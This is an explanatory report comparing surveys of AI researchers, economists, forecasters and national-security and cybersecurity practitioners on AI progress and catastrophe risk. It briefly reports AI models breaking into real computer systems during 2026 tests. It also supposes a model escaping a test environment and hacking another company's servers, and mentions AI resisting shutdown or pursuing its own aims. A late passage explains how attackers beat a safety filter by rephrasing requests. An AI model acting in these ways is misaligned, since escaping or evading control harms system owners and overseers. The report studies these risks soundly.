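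These checks would miss a bias if, among researchers who look the same on paper, the worried ones were more likely to reply. There is some indirect evidence against this, because only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have been a large part of the sample.

Dietterich was probably not the only person to look at the questions and leave. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If, as an extreme case, all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share of people giving it at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 49 percent. That would weaken the headline result but not overturn it. Nobody can do the same calculation for the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

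None of this answers the objection about framing, because a perfectly representative sample would have faced the same questions. The three extinction questions test that objection better, because they mention "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" without telling respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. If that assumption were inflating the numbers, these questions should have produced lower ones. Instead, 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 38 percent on the question that made the assumption. However, all respondents answered both kinds of question in one survey, so the assumption may have influenced their other answers.

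Dietterich's doubts about rigor are better supported. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave example odds for other rare events. AI researchers may be less affected because they are used to working with numbers, but nobody has run the same experiment on them. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues also found a lower median of 2 percent for extremely bad outcomes among 524 machine learning researchers. So the AI Impacts survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but weak evidence that the chance is 5 percent instead of 1 or 10.

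UCL's result deserves at least as much caution. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply, but they report no comparison of respondents with non-respondents. They also asked for only one worry, which favors harms that people see every day, much as asking for a probability of extinction favors people who find the idea worth quantifying.

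### Other surveys, and how they have aged

O'Donovan and colleagues summarize three other recent surveys, all published in 2025. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into types by their patterns of answers. The largest type was "ambivalent", people who saw both high risks and high benefits. It included 41 percent of the scientists but only 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of the scientists were positive and 9.5 percent were skeptical. An ambivalent scientist might say in one survey that AI could cause a catastrophe and in another that it will do more good than harm.

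Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation, so support for regulation is a poor sign of how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

The third survey, of 475 AAAI members, found that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the UCL survey, in which 51 percent called AGI inevitable, because a person can believe that AGI is certain to come but will require a new idea. Of the AAAI members, 77 percent would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

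AI has changed a great deal since these people answered. The UCL survey closed on July 22, 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a kind of model that works through a problem step by step before answering. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the summer of 2026 models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Whether this progress counts against the view of the 76 percent depends on what "current approaches" meant. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding them for correct answers, so a skeptic of scaling can say that progress needed more than scale, while a believer can reply that companies then scaled up that kind of training too. Either way, the AAAI members were judging an earlier generation of AI, so their answer should not stand in for what researchers think now.

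Machine learning researchers' forecast about their own jobs has aged badly. Of the four occupations in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents expected AI researchers to be the last that machines could replace, after truck drivers and surgeons. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name a job that would be among the last to go, the most common kind of answer was a computer or mathematical occupation. Less than three years later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It is now hard to defend the idea that an AI researcher's job would be safer than a truck driver's, although the companies may be too confident, and automating research is not quite the same as replacing every researcher. Technical training evidently did not help respondents foresee this, and it may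 even have led them to overrate how hard their work is to automate.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 language-processing researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a sizable minority was already worried before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a language model. Because "plausible" could mean any probability from 1 percent upward, the result can't be compared directly with the 5 percent median.

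### Do researchers want AI to slow down?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose somewhat or much slower, 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent somewhat or much faster.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 35 percent, because the 2023 question covered AI progress in general and its slowest option was "much slower", not a stop. Someone could want the most powerful models to slow down and medical AI to speed up. The result also depends on how the organizers found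 their respondents and how many worked for companies, since company and university researchers may disagree about self-improving AI. The new figure is a reason to repeat the 2023 question, which would better show whether opinion has changed.

The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for something more limited. They warned of a "real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing it down, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Some signers are senior and have a substantial stake in their companies' success, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. But a list of signatures leaves out everyone who refused to sign or never saw the statement, so it can't show what share of the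 companies' researchers would agree.

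## Do computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters give different odds?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best source for comparing professions, since surveys of machine learning researchers can't show whether economists or policy specialists would answer differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has put the same questions to several professions, roughly every month, since June 2025. So far the professions have given much the same forecasts of AI progress, and the panel's forecasts have tended to be too low. There is less evidence on how their views of catastrophe compare.

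### How the institute chose the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They compiled lists of names for four groups. The last column counts everyone who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Main sources of names | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors, and authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
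| AI industry employees | Contributors to leading models, and staff of heavily funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who attended conferences on AI | 68 |
| AI policy experts | Research staff at think tanks and similar institutions | 119 |

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had already taken part in the institute's research. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

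These groups are based more on people's current jobs than on their training. If Murphy and colleagues invited someone because of their academic papers in computer science, but that person now works at an AI company, they count as industry. A difference between computer scientists and industry employees could therefore come from where they work. The policy group could include people with almost any degree.

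Some groups were much more likely to take part than others. Of the 1,640 people on the industry lists, 57 took part (3.5 percent), compared with 11 percent of those on the policy lists. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the people invited but only 8 percent of those who answered, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, and their main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

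### Similar forecasts of progress

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four expert groups. They looked at 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower progress, such as what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide. Many asked about several dates, or for a low, middle and high estimate, which made 68 forecasts. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, and 32 of them (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level.

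Murphy and colleagues describe 32 significant results as similar to what chance would produce, which is a little generous, since chance would produce about 20. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be hard to attribute to chance. But they are far from independent. Someone who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will also expect many in 2030, so one unusual group can produce several significant results.

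Murphy and colleagues also warn that comparisons between such small groups have limited power to detect a difference. With 76 people on each side, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. LEAP could easily miss smaller gaps.

The tests did show differences between experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted significantly less progress than experts in 26 percent of the forecasts and significantly more in 4 percent. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. Comparing 339 experts with 60 superforecasters is only slightly better at detecting differences than comparing two of the expert groups, so sample size can't explain most of the contrast. Being a superforecaster seems to have mattered more than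 an expert's profession.

All 14 questions were about how fast AI would improve and spread, and none were about catastrophe. People who agree about the pace can still disagree about the consequences.

LEAP's February 2026 survey shows signs of such a disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the survey's results by group. It describes "rapid" progress as AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62 percent in the United States. All survey figures are medians.

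| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Annual US growth around 2050, if progress is rapid | Labor force participation in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 4.0% | 55% |
| AI industry and policy | 23% | 6.0% | 52% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.5% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.4% | 56% |
| Public | 20% | 5.0% | 60% |

The groups' median estimates of the chance of rapid progress range from 15 to 23 percent, a smaller spread than among economists alone, the middle half of whom gave 10 to 30 percent. But economists expected the same technology to have milder effects than the other experts did. In the researchers' survey, economists often explained such forecasts by citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Economists study this history in their training, so the difference may be a real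 effect of background, but the answers still overlap a great deal. The middle half of computer scientists forecast labor force participation between 30 and 57 percent, and the middle half of economists between 47 and 60 percent.

### How much of the disagreement lies between professions?

The between-group share can also be calculated for four groups. Suppose equal numbers of computer scientists, industry employees, economists and policy experts estimate the chance of a disaster. The four groups average 8, 10, 10 and 12 percent, and the standard deviation within each group is 15 percentage points.

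The overall average is 10 percent. The four group averages differ from it by 2, 0, 0 and 2 points, so the variance between groups is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. The variance within groups is 15 × 15 = 225. Differences between groups therefore account for 2/227, or about 0.9 percent, of the total variance.

Suppose one profession sees 50 percent more risk than another, and you pick one person at random from each. If the estimates followed a bell curve, the person from the more worried profession would give the higher number only about 57 percent of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

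Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry employees, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey was separate from LEAP and far more demanding, taking eight hours on average. The researchers report that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. They also decomposed the variance in the forecasts, but this can't establish that finding, because they ran the decomposition separately for each group, and once for all the experts together, without a term for profession.

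The researchers did decompose some forecasts, including the economists' forecasts of US growth up to 2030. Each economist gave a low, middle and high estimate, and the researchers fitted a curve to these to show how likely that economist thought each growth rate was. Each economist also estimated the chance that progress would be rapid rather than slow or moderate. The researchers then combined all the curves into one and split its variance into four parts.

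| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given speed of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the speed of AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreements with one another are much more about how AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly over the technology rather than the economics.

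Karger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this result. "Rapid progress" covers a wide range, so one economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more powerful. The method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, even though they disagree about AI. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations suggested they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

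The paper does not report the effect of profession, but its standard deviations allow an estimate for economists compared with industry and policy respondents combined. For growth up to 2030, the standard deviation is 1.494 points among the economists, 1.505 among the others and 1.499 for everyone together. The overall figure would be clearly higher than the other two if the groups' averages were far apart. It is not, so profession explains almost none of the variation in these forecasts.

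Profession explains more of the variation in forecasts of growth around 2050, accounting for 1 to 2 percent of the total variance by the same rough calculation. Most of that total is people's uncertainty about their own forecasts. The between-group share leaves that uncertainty out and counts only disagreement between people, of which profession accounts for about 5 to 8 percent. That is several times the share in the invented example, but it still leaves more than nine-tenths of the disagreement unexplained.

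The professions differed more on policy than on forecasts. A federal job guarantee had the support of 14 percent of the economists, compared with 35 percent of the industry and policy respondents and 57 percent of the public. People who make the same forecast can want different policies, so a survey of forecasts alone may understate how much profession matters.

### The odds of catastrophe

In LEAP's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026 and focused on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's answers.

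| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summaries of this survey and of the April–May survey on AGI timelines give one median for all the experts and don't split it by profession, so they don't show whether, say, economists are less worried about catastrophe than computer scientists. Beliefs about the speed of AI progress do seem to matter a great deal, since the median for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid.

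The experts' answers imply an overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 of about 4 to 8 percent, if the risks under slow, moderate and rapid progress are weighted by the chances the experts gave each scenario in February. This assumes that the risk under moderate progress lies somewhere between the other two. The figure is rough because medians don't combine exactly.

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would follow the first serious accidents. Some expected governments to respond with protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Predicting that response requires judgment about politics as much as technology, and computer scientists have no obvious advantage in it.

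Superforecasters rated smaller disasters as more likely than experts did. They gave a median 70 percent chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public.

In 2022, superforecasters and AI specialists were much further apart. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. In the results, which the institute introduced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. For an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of people, the medians were 12 and 2.1 percent.

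News reports sometimes drop the distinction between specialists and superforecasters. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3 percent. That was the specialists' figure, and the article doesn't mention that the superforecasters' figure was far lower.

The specialists and superforecasters differed much less about the inputs to AI progress. According to a post about the tournament by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the specialists' forecasts implied that spending on the largest AI training runs would grow by 5.7 to 19.5 percent a year, and the superforecasters' implied 6.4 to 11 percent. Both ranges were far below the 34 to 91 percent that the research group Epoch AI used. Since the two groups expected fairly similar growth in spending, most of the eightfold gap probably came from different views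 of what advanced AI would do.

The tournament also shows a weakness of the between-group share. The gap between 0.38 and 3 percent is under three percentage points. If estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the example above, that gap would explain less than 1 percent of the variance. Yet someone who believes the higher figure has reason to spend up to eight times as much on prevention. Ratios are often the better measure for rare disasters. If we measured the estimates on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, and the standard deviation within each group were a factor of ten, the same gap would explain about 17 percent of the variance.

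This result doesn't contradict LEAP's finding about professions, because the tournament compared AI specialists with generalist forecasters, not computer scientists with economists. Self-selection may have widened the gap, since people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to specialize in its risks and to enter a tournament about extinction. The institute later used a structured debate between 22 worried and skeptical forecasters to investigate what caused the gap.

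### Disputed questions and summaries

The most serious criticism of LEAP concerns a result from its first survey. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030, which is different from asking how likely rapid progress is. A panelist could be 95 percent sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it was.

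Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report and blog post that month. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This was a good response, but we still don't know what probability those experts would have given the scenario. The mistake matters less for comparing professions, because every group answered the same question.

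The AGI forecasts are for when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and other experts' opinions of it. Someone who thinks AGI is close but expects economists to deny that it exists for years after it arrives should give a later date than when they expect AGI itself.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It includes AI that can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and do half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Anyone who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose. Karger and colleagues, whose own survey used similar scenarios, told respondents that reasonable people might disagree with the labels and that they should pick the best overall match. AI has since improved quickly at software, so the objection now applies more to the scenario's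 other parts, such as robots that unload dishwashers in some homes.

The institute's summaries have drawn complaints too. In February 2026 it published results on when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views, and that the institute's blog post about the results left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment maintains the list from which LEAP recruited its superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people see them. Still, a short summary is a poor basis for claims about how any group thinks.

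### Who has been accurate?

Experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, LEAP's members forecast the best score an AI model would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the test had only 15 hard problems and that the new model had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

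The same thing happened the following spring with a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model could handle tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. By May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

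The follow-up to the 2022 tournament also found, according to Murphy and colleagues, that the experts had expected more AI progress than the superforecasters, but that both groups had significantly underestimated the progress made by 2025. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI models' scores on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. The superforecasters' record of accurate forecasts about geopolitics evidently gave them no advantage on this subject.

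Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In 2025 and 2026, panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 levels for superforecasters and by 0.20 for experts. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. For example, their median year for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

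None of this shows which of the four professions forecasts best. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy, but the groups will probably have similar errors because they made similar forecasts of progress.

### From benchmarks to catastrophes

LEAP's experts think catastrophe is several times more likely if AI progress is rapid, so people who wrongly expected slow progress have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. However, the people who forecast the benchmarks best are not necessarily right about extinction.

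A good score on recent benchmark forecasts is weak evidence of skill. These forecasts all came due during the same few years of fast progress, so someone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well without any insight, but badly if progress had stalled.

Forecasting benchmarks and forecasting catastrophe also require different knowledge, so someone could be excellent at the first and still be very bad at the second. A benchmark forecast mostly extends a trend that forecasters can check every few months. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether people can control advanced AI, what criminals and governments do with it, and how well societies respond to warnings.

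Finally, forecasters get almost no feedback on rare events. Suppose one expert gives a 0.08 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1 percent. The second estimate is more than 12 times the first, but both experts expect no catastrophe by then. If you initially thought the two were equally likely to be right, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe should raise your confidence in the first expert only from 50 to 50.2 percent. Murphy and colleagues plan to study whether people who forecast the short run accurately hold different views about the long run. That would show what good forecasters believe about catastrophe, but not whether they are right.

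## How do cybersecurity and national security practitioners judge AI risk?

LEAP has no group for military officers, diplomats, intelligence analysts or security engineers, although they would have to handle many of the emergencies that its members forecast. The fullest survey of such people comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 US national security practitioners. Their most common fear is that hostile people will use AI as a weapon, but many also see a substantial chance that humans will lose control of AI.

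### Who took part

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the survey, and IST offered each $150. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies.

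Respondents could name more than one area of expertise. Of these, 55 percent named technology or technology policy, 35 percent defense, 28 percent diplomacy, 16 percent intelligence, 16 percent cybersecurity, and 15 percent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The typical respondent was therefore closer to a technology policy specialist, whom LEAP might have put in its policy group, than to a military or cybersecurity practitioner.

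Ninety-three percent of the sample had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably has too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample from the same networks would have had the same slant, so the foreword, by IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general, is wrong to describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction".

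The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Two of the report's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. IST says that its funders don't determine its conclusions. Still, FLI's campaigning is a reason to check the headline claims against the underlying numbers, and some of those claims are too strong.

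The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed one of the summer's incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. The answers are best read as opinions from just before the incidents.

### Misuse and loss of control

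Respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. These were the leading answers.

| Threat | In the top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The question's wording partly explains the first result, because "threats to national security" makes people think of enemies. But the AI researchers in the UCL survey, who named what worried them most, also put malicious use first, so this ranking is evidently not peculiar to people with a security background. The last threat in the table doesn't involve an enemy. One respondent worried about which human skills would decline and which backups AI would remove unnoticed.

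Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Their median respondent expected such systems in 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. The median LEAP expert named 2050, but the two surveys asked about AGI too differently to attribute the whole 18-year gap to profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two forecasts they cite, from the prediction site Metaculus, is about "weakly general" AI, which sounds easier to achieve.

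Respondents then estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters near both ends, so few respondents gave an answer close to the median. The press release incorrectly says that 33 percent of respondents expected the scenario.

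The press release also describes the event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a condition missing from the report's own account. If a model escaped from a test environment, broke into another company's servers and kept going until engineers shut it down, it would have operated outside human control, but people would have regained control. If some respondents had this kind of event in mind and others imagined a permanent loss, they could give answers as far apart as 15 and 75 percent while agreeing about what AI is likely to do.

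Respondents thought mass death was much less likely. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance. Most of the rest gave lower figures, usually between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many respondents must therefore either think that a loss of control would not cause enormous casualties or have understood "outside human control" in the milder sense.

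These figures give little reason to think that security practitioners are unusually afraid of catastrophe. The median LEAP expert gave a 5 percent chance by 2050, if AI progress is rapid, to a disaster with at least 80 times as many deaths as the one that IST's respondents considered roughly as likely.

They were also almost evenly divided on whether AI development should favor safety or speed. Thirty-two percent leaned toward safety, 29 percent toward speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but in a sample of 111 the difference between the safety and speed groups is about three people.

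### What the 61 percent means

The most quoted result is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues got this figure by comparing each person's answers to two questions, the one about 10 million deaths and one about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents answered both by choosing a range, such as 1 percent to under 5 percent.

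Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Converted from percentages, the results are as follows.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61 percent combines the first two rows, which hold 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. The nine people in the middle row are hard to classify, because that row includes both someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and would accept 4 percent, and someone who thinks it is 4 percent and would accept 1. Without them, the share who clearly saw too much risk falls below half. The report's discussion is wrong about both the share and the date when it states that most respondents believe the risk right now exceeds their own threshold. The question covered the years up to 2050.

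The figure is also weak evidence of how dangerous these people think AI is. An official who estimates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and would accept at most half a percent counts toward the 61 percent, while a colleague who estimates 15 percent and would accept 25 percent doesn't. Of all respondents, 35 percent set their limit for acceptable risk below 1 percent, and another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to set one.

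The answer is still striking because it comes from people who have spent years weighing military risks against strategic advantage. At least 25 of them think the country is heading toward taking more risk than it should. But surveys of other professions haven't asked the same two questions, so there is no way to tell whether security practitioners are less tolerant of risk than, say, economists.

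### Differences between specialists

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't break down their forecasts of AGI, loss of control or catastrophe by area of expertise, and their sample is too small for a reliable comparison. Only about 18 of the 111 respondents (16%) specialized in cybersecurity. If half of the other respondents agreed with a statement, the share among those 18 would have to be about 25 percentage points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. The areas of expertise also overlap, so the same person could count as a specialist in both diplomacy and cybersecurity.

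The report says that respondents split along professional lines over the best opportunity AI offers, with most emphasizing preventing conflict and a minority emphasizing American primacy. It gives no numbers for this split.

Forty-two respondents completed an optional section on cybersecurity, meant for people who knew the subject. The report calls them mostly cybersecurity experts, which seems inconsistent with the roughly 18 such experts in the whole sample. Among the 42, 88 percent expected AI to bring large gains for defenders, but 57 percent thought it would tilt the balance toward attackers. Their highest-rated danger was AI that finds software flaws and turns them into weapons, which 52 percent called a critical risk. None were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48 percent said this depended entirely on how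 the system was built.

The section on nuclear weapons also had 42 respondents, but they worried more about accidents than about enemies. A false warning during a crisis, for example, could start an unintended war. Sixty-two percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share chose trusting a machine too much when time is short.

Of the 25 people who answered on chemical and biological weapons, 70 percent thought AI was already adding meaningfully to bioweapons risk or would within three years. They disagreed about how much a new pathogen design matters. Several said that inventing a pathogen is easy and that the real obstacles are growing, storing and spreading it. Detailed knowledge of a weapon can evidently make people less impressed by what AI adds to it.

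### What civilian security professionals are asked

Most people who work in security protect the networks of organizations such as banks, hospitals and shops, and their professional bodies survey them often. The two largest sources of recent data are ISC2, a membership organization for cybersecurity professionals, and ISACA, whose members work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. The questions in their 2026 surveys concern attacks, errors, data, jobs and everyday management, and neither organization reports any result about AGI, extinction or catastrophe.

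ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) covers 856 professionals who use AI in their work. Asked about more autonomous AI in security operations, 62 percent were highly concerned about over-reliance on its recommendations, and 61 percent about undetected errors that could spread quickly across systems. They had reason for concern, since only about one in ten had not yet seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome at their organization.

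Within the profession, people's worry was linked to their experience of AI at work. Among those who said AI had made their job more stressful, 71 percent were highly concerned about over-reliance, compared with 56 percent of those whose stress had fallen. Checking bad output all day may make people distrust AI, or people who distrust AI may find it more stressful to use.

*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports that the risks respondents cited most were misinformation (82 percent), privacy violations (74 percent) and social engineering (60 percent), which means tricking people into giving up access or information. False information also ranked first among the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, and second in IST's ranking. The questions differed too much to compare the percentages, but people in all three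 groups clearly worry about false information.

ISACA came closest to the subject of control when it asked how quickly an organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 56 percent of respondents didn't know. Thirty-nine percent didn't know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI when something goes wrong. These answers suggest that many organizations would be slow to stop an AI system even if it didn't resist, though they aren't evidence about whether AI will ever resist a shutdown.

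The 2025 surveys had an even narrower outlook. ISACA (2025) asked 2,963 professionals what would keep them awake in the following year, and 59 percent chose AI-driven cyber threats and deepfakes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Driven Social Engineering Top Cyber Threat for 2026, ISACA Survey Reveals* (2025), AI-driven social engineering ranked above ransomware for the first time in ISACA's results. Channel Insider's *ISC2 Report* shows similar concern among ISC2's respondents, 52 percent of whom named advances in AI among the technologies that could do the most harm to security, while 34 percent named agentic AI and 32 percent named quantum computing.

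These surveys don't show that security professionals dismiss catastrophe, because catastrophe wasn't among the answers they could choose. Adding one question about it to a workforce study like the one ISC2 (2025) published in December would be an easy way to find out what the profession thinks. That study reached 16,029 people, almost six times as many as the AI Impacts survey.

### Adversaries, worst cases and untested claims

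Security practitioners, unlike most engineers, work against an opponent who adapts. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. The filter would remove nearly all of the danger if people made such requests only by accident, but an attacker can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

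This leads practitioners to reason from worst cases and distrust untested claims, and both habits make it easy for them to take AI misuse seriously. Criminal gangs and hostile governments already have known motives and a long record, so AI only has to make them faster or more numerous to increase the threat. One of IST's respondents wrote, "I don't think AI systems will break security", but expected AI to be very efficient at exploiting the gaps that most organizations already have.

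An AI system with goals of its own is a less familiar kind of opponent. Believing in this threat requires a security engineer to accept that software could pursue an aim its operators never gave it and work against them to achieve it. Until the summer of 2026, there were few cases outside the laboratory. People in security have also heard many vendors exaggerate what their products can do, and predictions of superhuman AI often come from companies that sell AI. Some of IST's respondents said that companies manipulate the definition of AGI to attract investment. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence aren't useful ideas for making policy.

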